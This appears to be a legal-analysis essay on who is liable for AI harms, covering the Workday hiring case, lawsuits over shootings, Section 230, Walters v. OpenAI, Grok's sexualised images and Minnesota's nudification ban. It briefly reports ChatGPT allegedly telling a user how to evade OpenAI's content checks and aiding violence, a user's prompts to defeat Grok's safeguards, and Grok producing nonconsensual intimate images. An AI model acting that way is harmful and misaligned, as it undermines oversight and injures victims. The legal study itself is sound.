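Discrimination law can apply to a supplier that acts as its customer's agent. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications, after employers had repeatedly turned him down. American anti-discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, so he did not have to sue each employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for Northern California let the claim proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their screening to Workday. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court again refused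 to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case against Workday. Members must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. In November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

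Workday says that two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. If that is right, many members of the group may have no evidence that the software harmed them. But the comparison relies on applicants' own reports and cannot show what the software did to any one applicant. Bot Mutiny notes that these are only Workday's arguments. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

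In the homework chain, Workday would be Firm C, because it sells a finished product to organisations that use it. The agency theory moves responsibility one step up the chain, from the employer to Workday. It may not reach the developer of a general-purpose model that Workday's suppliers might use, since the employer does not hand its hiring decisions to that developer. The theory also suits discrimination better than bodily injury, because the discrimination statutes already name agents and the task the employer hands over is easy to identify.

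### When the user commits a crime

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over a single school shooting. Other suits concern suicide, delusions and mental health. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT itself, so these cases can clarify what a developer owes the public but not how it should share damages with a separate deployer.

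The shootings raise an extra problem because a person chose to commit a crime. Courts often treat such a choice as breaking the link between an earlier careless act and the injury, unless the crime was foreseeable. A company also normally has no duty to protect one person from another unless it has a special relationship with one of them.

Both points matter in the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One survivor has sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In a motion to dismiss one of the suits, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack has told a court that the First Amendment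 does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The plaintiffs can answer the point about duty by arguing that OpenAI's product gave help, not only that OpenAI failed to give a warning. In tort cases, courts have long been more willing to impose a duty on someone who contributes to a danger than on a bystander. Foreseeability is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. OpenAI may not have known of this plan, but a jury might think it should have expected some users to ask for help with violence.

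OpenAI knew more about the user in the Tumbler Ridge case. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the British Columbia town and injured dozens before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and employees had discussed calling the police. The province has since sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

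OpenAI can't easily say that it knew nothing about Van Rootselaar, so it relies heavily on the argument that it had no duty to warn police. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the court filings, the company denies that it had a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens a specific person. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her chats selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times.

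Judging by those numbers, the safeguards often worked, but the plaintiffs only need to show that they failed when it mattered. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had told her how to avoid OpenAI's content checks and how to make a 3D-printed gun. She kept using ChatGPT after the ban. The plaintiffs say an update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version, said she would switch to another AI tool, and cut her use by more than 90%.

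The courts do not appear to have ruled on either motion to dismiss by early December 2026. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Jacqueline Corley has decided that most of the chat records in the court papers should be public. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the state of Florida's own consumer protection suit against OpenAI to a state court. Neither decision settles whether OpenAI is liable.

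In a longer chain, a duty to warn would fall mainly on B and C, because they are more likely than A to see a user's messages. A could still face a claim that the model gave dangerous help, because A trained it.

### When looking for risks creates evidence

In both *Garcia* and the Tumbler Ridge cases, plaintiffs use the companies' own caution against them, and a company that never looked for problems would have left less evidence. Garcia cited Google employees' worries about a model, and the company's decision to hold it back, as proof of knowledge. British Columbia's claim includes a discussion about the police that OpenAI's staff had after noticing a dangerous user.

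Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of liability as a way to govern AI, because society depends on developers to discover risks that few outsiders understand. If A tests its model on teenagers' questions about food, a bad result may be evidence that A could foresee the child's injury. To avoid creating that evidence, A might test less or not write the results down. Courts can counter this by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. But that works best for dangers a reasonable developer would already know to look for, and the newest risks are the most likely to go unexamined.

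Under strict liability, the family would not need A's test results to prove carelessness, but they might still need them to prove that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that no adjustment to liability rules will be enough, and that government bodies or neutral outside experts should check, before anyone is hurt, how developers investigate and reduce risks.

Congress discussed rules of this sort in September 2026. The Senate draft that would give developers a duty of care also involved federal courts in decisions to block a model's release, Rozen reported. It would have overridden state AI laws too (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Meanwhile, Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

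The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a text and that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. No such bill appears to have passed by early December.

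Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy later introduced a narrower bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable when the agents hack into computers, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). When Hawley announced his plans, he said AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators at Hawley's hearing to go further and adopt strict liability for developers.

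A House Democrat's draft aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That is closer to what the family of the child with the fasting plan would need than the hacking bill, which would do nothing for her.

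## The user should answer, and AI firms should be immune

The child who followed the fasting plan was the homework helper's user as well as its victim, so a rule that held only users liable would leave her family with nobody to sue. The rule makes more sense when a user sets out to hurt someone else. Suppose a pupil uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks an image tool to undress her. He chose her and knew she had not agreed, while the firms behind the tool knew none of this. People who would hold only him responsible compare the model to a camera or a word processor, whose makers aren't liable for blackmail pictures or libellous letters produced with them. Elon Musk took this view in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, were generating large numbers of images that undressed strangers. He wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face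 the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

A firm often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A novelist and a stalker may both ask for a threatening letter in the same words, and only they know how they will use it. If the firm were liable for harm caused by the stalker's letter, it would have a reason to refuse the novelist too.

The cost of lawsuits adds to the problem. Suppose an AI firm earns one cent per answer, and one answer in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. Legal defence then costs five cents per answer on average, five times the firm's revenue, even if it wins every case. A large company could perhaps raise its prices or settle in bulk, but a new one would probably close. Congress accepted a similar argument about websites in 1996. Defenders of that decision say it let online services grow without vetting every post, though how much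 it contributed to that growth still has to be established.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 came out of two court cases. In 1991, a court held that CompuServe, which did not review what people posted on its forums, was not liable for a defamatory post. In 1995, another court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable, partly because it removed offensive posts. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recalled that such decisions gave services "a perverse incentive not to moderate". Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive.

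A court that applies the statute asks three questions:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an "interactive computer service"? The term covers almost any service that lets many people reach a server, so it includes websites, cloud hosts and probably any chatbot that runs online.
2. Would the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material? A claim that a site should have monitored its users' posts does so. A claim that the site broke its own promise to a customer may not.
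3. Did someone else provide the material? The statute counts as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so one post can have two providers.

Most disputes about AI depend on the third question. In the Ninth Circuit, a service becomes a co-creator if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case concerned Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings they saw. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. But the site remained immune for what users wrote in an open comment box, even when it was discriminatory.

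Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or certain claims over sex trafficking. So a textbook publisher could still sue over a copied chapter, and federal prosecutors could still charge a company over child sexual abuse material.

### Four outputs under the test

Suppose a pupil asks the homework helper about a teacher, Mr Hale. The helper finds a newspaper article claiming that he was convicted of theft, and it shows the pupil the claim word for word. The accusation came from the newspaper, so Firms A, B and C are in much the same position as a search engine. They have a good defence even if the newspaper was wrong.

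If the helper summarises the article instead, a court would have to compare the summary with the source. A summary that repeats the newspaper's mistake in new words is still making the newspaper's accusation. But if the article reported that a jury had acquitted Hale and the summary says he was convicted, the model has added the false claim.

A fabricated statement is even harder to defend. If no article exists and the model invents the conviction, the firms could only blame the pupil for asking "Who is Mr Hale?", a question that contains no accusation. The firms would have a better argument if the pupil had asked for a realistic news report about Hale stealing from the school, because the pupil would then have supplied the false accusation that the model wrote up.

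The classmate's photograph falls between these cases. The pupil supplied her face and the instruction to undress her, and the model generated the naked body. The body makes the picture unlawful, so the material contribution test seems to make the firm a co-creator. The firm could reply that the pupil asked for exactly that result and the model only carried out his decision.

Section 230's protection depends on whether the material came from *another* provider, so it could cover some firms in a chain and not others. If a court treated an invented conviction as Firm A's creation, B could argue that it had only passed on A's words. C could argue the same unless its own instructions had encouraged the model to guess. Section 230 might then protect the firms nearer the user but not the developer, even though A's defenders hope it will.

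Cox told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that Section 230 protects a service only if it did not help create the content, so ChatGPT has no such defence for what it writes. Wyden agreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, hearing a case about YouTube's recommendations that year, remarked that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing or arranging what others have written. Jess Miers, a lawyer who studies internet speech, argues that the statute does cover chatbots, because their answers depend on what the user types and on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine's previews do. None of these remarks binds a court, and a legislator's later account of a statute usually counts for less than its wording. But the wording also favours Cox when a chatbot fabricates something, since a service need only be responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content to lose protection.

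### How courts have treated AI features

Courts have mostly considered AI as a feature added to a social network. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts AI that moderates posts with AI that rewrites them. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in Northern California held that X did not lose Section 230's protection by using generative AI for moderation. A moderation tool decides whether a post stays up, but the user still wrote it.

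Tools that improve adverts have caused companies more trouble. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), an Australian mining billionaire sued over scam adverts that used his likeness. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), investors say that adverts they clicked on, in which well-known financial figures seemed to promote investments, drew them into a penny-stock fraud. Both plaintiffs argued that Meta's advertising software had helped to make the adverts. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) explains that the investors in *Bouck* based this argument on three tools, one of which automatically chose each advert's format. The judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's contribution was material and let claims of negligence and aiding fraud go ahead.

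In June the court dismissed *Bouck* despite the investors' earlier success, because federal securities law overrode their claims, according to Eric Goldman's blog (2026). The court had already rejected a companion suit whose plaintiffs did not allege that Meta co-created the adverts, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the *Bouck* ruling on Section 230 took the investors' allegations as true and binds no other court. Still, if merely adjusting adverts that scammers had started can make Meta a co-creator, a company whose model writes the whole text has a weaker defence.

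Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In 2019 the Second Circuit protected Facebook's suggestions of terrorist content, reasoning that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. In 2024 the Third Circuit refused to protect TikTok after its software showed a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge", because it regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. Massachusetts's highest court has since gone further, in a ruling against Meta that, according to Goldman's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230 in that state. But the Fifth Circuit has held that the statute overrides a Texas law requiring platforms to monitor and filter content.

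The Ninth Circuit's decision of August 10, 2026, concerned when Meta could appeal a ruling on Section 230. Thousands of plaintiffs say Facebook and Instagram encourage addiction in young people. A trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some of their claims but not others, and Meta tried to appeal immediately. Companies often call Section 230 an "immunity", and Meta argued that an immunity is worthless if a company has to go through a trial before it can claim it.

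The appeals court disagreed, holding that the statute offers a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so Meta would ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment before appealing. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case early or allow an early appeal, but the judge in the Meta cases had already refused such a request. The decision makes Section 230 less valuable to the firm that earns a cent per answer. If the trial judge rejects the defence, the firm may have to hand over documents and pay for a trial before an appeals court can reverse that ruling.

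Courts have not settled whether any of this protects a model's own output. Swift (2026) wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that the Grok controversy was far from certain to decide the question. Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) see judges becoming more reluctant to dismiss claims early when plaintiffs allege that an AI tool contributed to unlawful content.

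### Walters v. OpenAI

An AI company can win a defamation suit without immunity. In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. According to the summary, Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters or embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 a state judge ruled for the company before trial.

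She decided the case on ordinary defamation law, for several reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he gave it, OpenAI warned in its terms that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong, and Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false. Walters also had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. He argued in effect that releasing a model known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, which the judge considered too close to strict liability. As a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he couldn't. Finally, he admitted that he had lost nothing.

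The outcome in *Walters* depended largely on a sceptical reader who never published the story. A different plaintiff might do better. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI search summary falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If that is true, readers believed the statement and the company lost money. *Walters* weakens the claim that AI firms need a special immunity to survive, but it doesn't show that they will usually win.

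Walters could not hold the user, Riehl, responsible either, because Riehl had only asked an innocent question. When a model invents something harmful that the user didn't ask for, making only the user responsible would leave the victim with no one to sue.

### The Grok images

The Grok case should be a favorable test of the argument for user responsibility, because users asked for the images. It also avoids the usual dispute between firms over who is responsible, because xAI trains Grok, runs it and offers it to the public, and the same corporate group owns X, the social network where many of the images appeared.

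At the end of December 2025, X introduced a feature that let people edit a posted picture with Grok in one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over the next 11 days. It classed about 65% of the sample as photorealistic sexualised images, which implies about 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. It also estimated that 23,000 of these showed children, but it extrapolated that figure from about 100 images in the sample, so it is less exact than it looks. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

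Neither figure is a count of crimes. The Center included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and it did not examine the users' instructions, so it could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. But even a small fraction of 3 million would mean many victims. In mid-January xAI said it had blocked Grok on X from putting real people into revealing clothing. Users had made the requests, but the company could reduce the harm for everyone with one change.

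Victims have sued xAI. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Musk, filed a complaint in New York on January 15, as Baldocchi describes in *Defective by Design*. A class action followed in California eight days later. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a March suit by three Tennessee teenagers as a possible test of Section 230. British MP Jess Asato is also suing. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than $500 million for these and other claims.

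A social network's usual defence, that it only stored a file a user had uploaded, may do little to help xAI in one plaintiff's case. She posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X on January 2. The next day she found that Grok had turned it into another image and published the result, KQED reports. A stranger requested the image, but xAI's software made and posted it. xAI has asked the judge to pause the case while related criminal proceedings continue.

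X has a stronger position when it is only the host. Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* describes a ruling that Section 230 overrides a California law requiring platforms to remove users' election deepfakes. A single conversation can also involve both roles. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, considers what happens when X spreads a fake video and its users ask Grok whether it is real. The video came from the user who posted it, but any false assurance that it is genuine would come from Grok.

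xAI has also gone after a user. On July 14, 2026, it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he wrote prompts designed to defeat Grok's safeguards and so broke its terms of service. It wants damages and a permanent ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

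If the allegations are true, few people would dispute that Harwood should answer. But xAI is suing over its own losses, and any damages would go to the company, so the suit does nothing directly for the children. A victim who sued such a user would also have to find him, and he might not have the money to pay damages. According to material that Minnesota legislators received from RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

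### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota decided that suing users was not enough. In February 2026 three women told a legislative committee that a man they knew had used AI to make sexual images of them. Jessica Guistolise, who had trusted him for more than 20 years, said he had taken a photograph from her private Facebook account and had done the same to over 80 other women. Megan Hurley, another of the three, missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped trace the other women he had targeted.

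The resulting law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, passed with one vote against. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means altering an image of an identifiable person to show an intimate body part that the original did not, so realistically that a reasonable viewer would believe it belonged to that person. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

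The law exempts tools that require a user's own technical or artistic skill. Someone who makes a picture by hand in Photoshop is responsible for it, and Adobe, which makes Photoshop, is not. If a service does the work after a one-line request, its operator becomes responsible. This distinction answers the comparison with cameras and word processors, because a service is less like a tool when the user contributes little beyond the request.

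In the homework chain, the law would plainly cover C if its app offered such a feature. It might also cover B, which controls the service that generates the image, and A if A sold access to the model. The law is less clear about the developer of an open-weight image model that someone else has altered. The developer lets people download the software but does not control the altered copy, and running a model at home may or may not require enough skill for the exemption to apply.

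xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. It pointed out that the law has no exception for art, journalism or consenting adults. It also objected that the law punishes companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules, since it doesn't require the state to prove that a company knew what a user was doing. By xAI's arithmetic, 100,000 such images would mean $50 billion in penalties, TechSpot reports.

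The state replied in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). To show that it pursues offenders, xAI had told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and that 244 arrests had followed. The state's lawyers used the same numbers to show how much abuse continued despite that effort, and stressed that xAI could switch the feature off. The state can punish a user only if someone finds the image and there is a human offender within its reach, and removing an image helps only after the damage is done.

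Part of this argument comes from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court accepted that suing the distributor of file-sharing software may be the only practical course when its users break the law in huge numbers. The comparison is limited because the Court held distributors liable for promoting unlawful copying, whereas Minnesota's law applies whatever the company intended. Grok's "Spicy" mode might help to show promotion, but the state doesn't have to prove it.

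The state's First Amendment argument could hurt victims elsewhere. Its lawyers argued that the law regulates a product, not speech, because Grok's image tool merely helps users make their own content. They quoted *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, which protected a website under Section 230 for the same reason. If users alone create the images, xAI can say that someone else provided them. The Minnesota law leaves Section 230 untouched, so xAI could make this argument in Minnesota too. But the more xAI presents the images as its own protected expression, the harder it becomes to call them another party's information. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* (2026) warns, after an August ruling by a federal judge in California, that companies may even lose both the First Amendment and Section 230 defenses.

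Judge Donovan Frank resolved none of this when he twice refused to block the law. On July 31, before it took effect, he wrote in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026) that xAI's wait of nearly three months to sue suggested its harm was not immediate. On September 4 he concluded that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He thought xAI would have moved faster if it had feared irreparable harm, and he noted that it did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. He left the First Amendment question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), and called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News's *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI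 objection*.

Ticong (2026) noted in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by then. The threat of liability had therefore altered the product before anyone paid a penalty, although xAI would say that lawful images disappeared along with unlawful ones.

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended enforcement of the law while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought the law unconstitutional, or only that xAI's claim was serious enough to justify a pause. There appears to have been no further ruling on the law by early December.

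### The White House framework

The White House framework of March 2026 recommends barring states from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The Trump administration regards AI development as an interstate business with consequences for national security, and believes fifty legislatures should not each regulate it. If each state did, a developer in A's position would have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or, like xAI in Minnesota, offer a different product in each state.

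Congress has not enacted the recommendation, and its effect on a law like Minnesota's is uncertain. The framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children, including bans on child sexual abuse material made with AI, but Minnesota's law also protects adults and singles out one kind of software. The recommendation refers to developers, but xAI also hosts and deploys Grok, so a state could argue that it was penalising the company for running a service, not for training a model.

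Critics of the framework can use Minnesota's case to make a broader reply. Calling nudification "a third party's conduct" assumes that the user did it alone, when the user may have typed only a few words and the company's model produced the image. The framework's supporters can fairly answer that the user's intent makes those few words wrongful. But that explains why the user deserves punishment, not why a company that can switch off the feature should owe nothing, particularly to a victim who will never learn the user's name. Some critics would accept immunity until a company learns of a specific harmful output, and would make it liable only if it then failed to act.

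## Developers and hosts should answer once they have been told

When the homework helper invents a theft conviction for the teacher Mr Hale, nobody at Firms A, B or C has read the sentence, and probably nobody there has heard of him. To prepare for it, they would have had to anticipate every false statement the model could make about anyone. Once Hale writes to say that the conviction does not exist, the firms know which statement to stop. People who favour liability after notice think a developer or host should become responsible at this point. If the firms check his complaint and do nothing, the next pupil sees the accusation because they chose not to act. The rule also spares them from reading every conversation, which would be expensive and would intrude on pupils who had done nothing wrong.

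American libel law has long applied a similar rule to booksellers, who need not read every book they stock but can be liable for a libel in one after they learn of it.

China's highest court accepted much of this argument on September 7, 2026, in its first guidelines for AI disputes. Judges are to refer to "safe harbour rules" when deciding the liability of generative AI services, so a provider that promptly deletes content after a notice can avoid paying compensation. In Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026), Si Yanli, a court research official, explains that providers can hardly foresee what users will type or review each result, but under certain conditions they must act once the rights holder notifies them. Users who deliberately prompt a model to produce harmful output may also be liable, according to IAPP's *China sets a judicial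 benchmark for AI disputes*.

### Three laws that work by notice

Lawmakers wrote the main notice rules for files that users upload. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, added in 1998, covers only copyright. The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including fakes made with AI.

| | Section 512 | Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
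|---|---|---|---|
| What the notice must contain | The work, the copy's location, contact details, a signature, and statements of good faith and accuracy | Reasons, the exact location, usually a name and email address, and a statement of good faith | The image's location, contact details, a signature and a statement of good faith |
| Time to act | "Expeditiously" | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| How the uploader can object | Counter-notice to the host | Appeal within larger platforms, to an outside body or in court | No procedure in the act |
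| If the host ignores a valid notice | It loses its safe harbour | It loses its safe harbour, and regulators can fine it for breaching its duties | The government can seek a penalty |

Suppose a pupil uploads a scanned textbook chapter to a website for study notes. Under section 512, the publisher sends a notice to the site's registered agent, and the site removes the chapter and tells the pupil. If the pupil thinks the publisher made a mistake, she can send a counter-notice. The site restores the chapter after 10 to 14 working days unless the publisher sues her. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice or counter-notice can owe damages. The site must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It doesn't have to search for infringing files, but if it ignores an obviously infringing file, it can lose its protection from liability even without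 a notice.

Under the European rule, a notice gives a host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A court record clearing Hale might be enough, but an argument over whether a newspaper treated him fairly probably would not be. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, and requires larger platforms to suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices.

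The Take It Down Act is faster and protects the uploader less. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, though Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear. The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened a website for complaints. The agency accepts reports of platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them (FTC, 2026).

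The next day the FTC wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. In the letters, it warned that they appeared to lack a removal process and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation, but it made no formal finding. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the act, Orrick reports. In September the FTC was still inviting complaints in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have sued a platform under the act by early December.

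The letters asked for a way to remove images that appear on the companies' platforms. Minnesota's law bars a service from making such images at all. A nudify company could have a perfect removal process and still generate a new picture of the same woman the next day.

### Blocking a statement about Mr Hale

Firm A's model generates the sentence about Hale's conviction each time somebody asks, and may word it differently each time. No file at the firm contains it. Section 512 and the European safe harbour for hosts fit this poorly because both protect firms that store material for users. Deleting one pupil's chat would remove one copy of the accusation, but the model would be just as likely to repeat it.

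Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, therefore proposes "notice-and-blocking" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. In Hale's case it would work like this:

1. Hale sends the company the answer and points out that the article it cites does not exist.
2. An employee looks for the article and for any record of a conviction.
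3. Having found neither, the employee adds the accusation to a table of statements that the product must not make.
4. A filter compares each new answer with the table and removes the accusation before the user sees it.

The company would write the filter once and add to the table as complaints came in, without changing the model. If it didn't act fairly promptly on a complaint, Volokh would treat any repetition as a knowing or reckless falsehood. That matters most to public figures, who must prove that degree of fault. Mark Walters, the radio host who lost his case against OpenAI, had not asked it for a correction before he sued.

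A simple filter would look for "Hale" near "convicted of theft" and miss "Hale went to prison for stealing from the school". It might also delete "Hale was never convicted of theft", which Hale would want people to read. A better filter would use a language model to compare meanings. Volokh accepts that any filter will miss some versions of the claim and block some harmless sentences, and asks only for reasonable steps. He would also make the company prove that a workable filter is impossible. He isn't very worried about users who trick the filter on purpose, because they will probably know not to trust the output.

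Blocking a name is harder when other people share it. If another Mr Hale, a builder in the next county, really was convicted of theft, the block would hide true information about him. The company could add the teacher's town, school and age to its table, but the answer might contain none of those details. The company would also then be keeping a list of damaging accusations matched to identifiable people, which would need protection.

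The builder could also send a notice falsely claiming that he was never convicted. Volokh's answer depends on whether the accusation has a source. If the model accurately repeats a credible newspaper, Volokh would not require the company to investigate who is right. But the company can quickly check whether an article contains a quotation that the model attributes to it. This approach protects accurate reporting against most false notices, but a person wronged by a newspaper would have to pursue the newspaper.

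A successful false notice may be hard to reverse. Under section 512, the uploader learns of the removal and can object, but a blocked output has no uploader. The newspaper doesn't know that the helper has stopped mentioning its story, and the pupil who asks about the builder never sees what the filter removed. Companies could publish their reasons for each block, but here that would repeat the accusation.

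The legal basis is also less settled than the bookshop comparison suggests. In *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, Volokh (2021) found that courts had not decided whether someone who innocently publishes a false statement becomes liable for leaving it online after learning the truth. An AI company would presumably face the same question if a court treated the model's words as the company's own. Volokh thinks AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, and sometimes more, because they build the programs that produce the libels. He would therefore also keep negligence claims available.

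### Which firm should receive the notice

Hale is most likely to write to Firm C, whose name is on the app. C could block the accusation in its own product or stop the helper answering questions about named people. Either change might take a day, but a pupil using a different app built on the same model could still see the claim. A filter at B would protect every product B serves, including many whose makers have never heard of Hale.

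If A retrained the model, the correction could reach products on any host that adopted the new version. But retraining is slow and expensive, and removing one false association may leave traces of it or make the model's output about other people less accurate. Retraining therefore makes little sense as a way to correct a single sentence. A thousand notices about invented convictions, however, would suggest a general fault, which A could address by training the model not to describe anyone's criminal record without a source.

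A notice to the platform that hosts an open-weight model can at most get the file removed from that platform. Hale would still have to find everyone who had already downloaded it, and some of them may be running the model on a laptop.

Notice given to C also doesn't reach A unless C passes it on. If C fixes its own product and stays silent, A can truthfully say it never knew. A law could require C to forward complaints about the underlying model, but A would need enough detail to tell a flaw in its weights from a mistake in C's instructions.

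Notice works better for Hale than for the child with the fasting plan, because he can recognise the falsehood and identify the sentence he wants stopped. The child trusted the plan, and her family found out what was wrong with it when she was in hospital. Their complaint could protect the next child if C treats it as a warning about diet advice to teenagers in general, rather than just blocking that plan, but it would not pay for the first child's treatment.

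### The Ultraman cases

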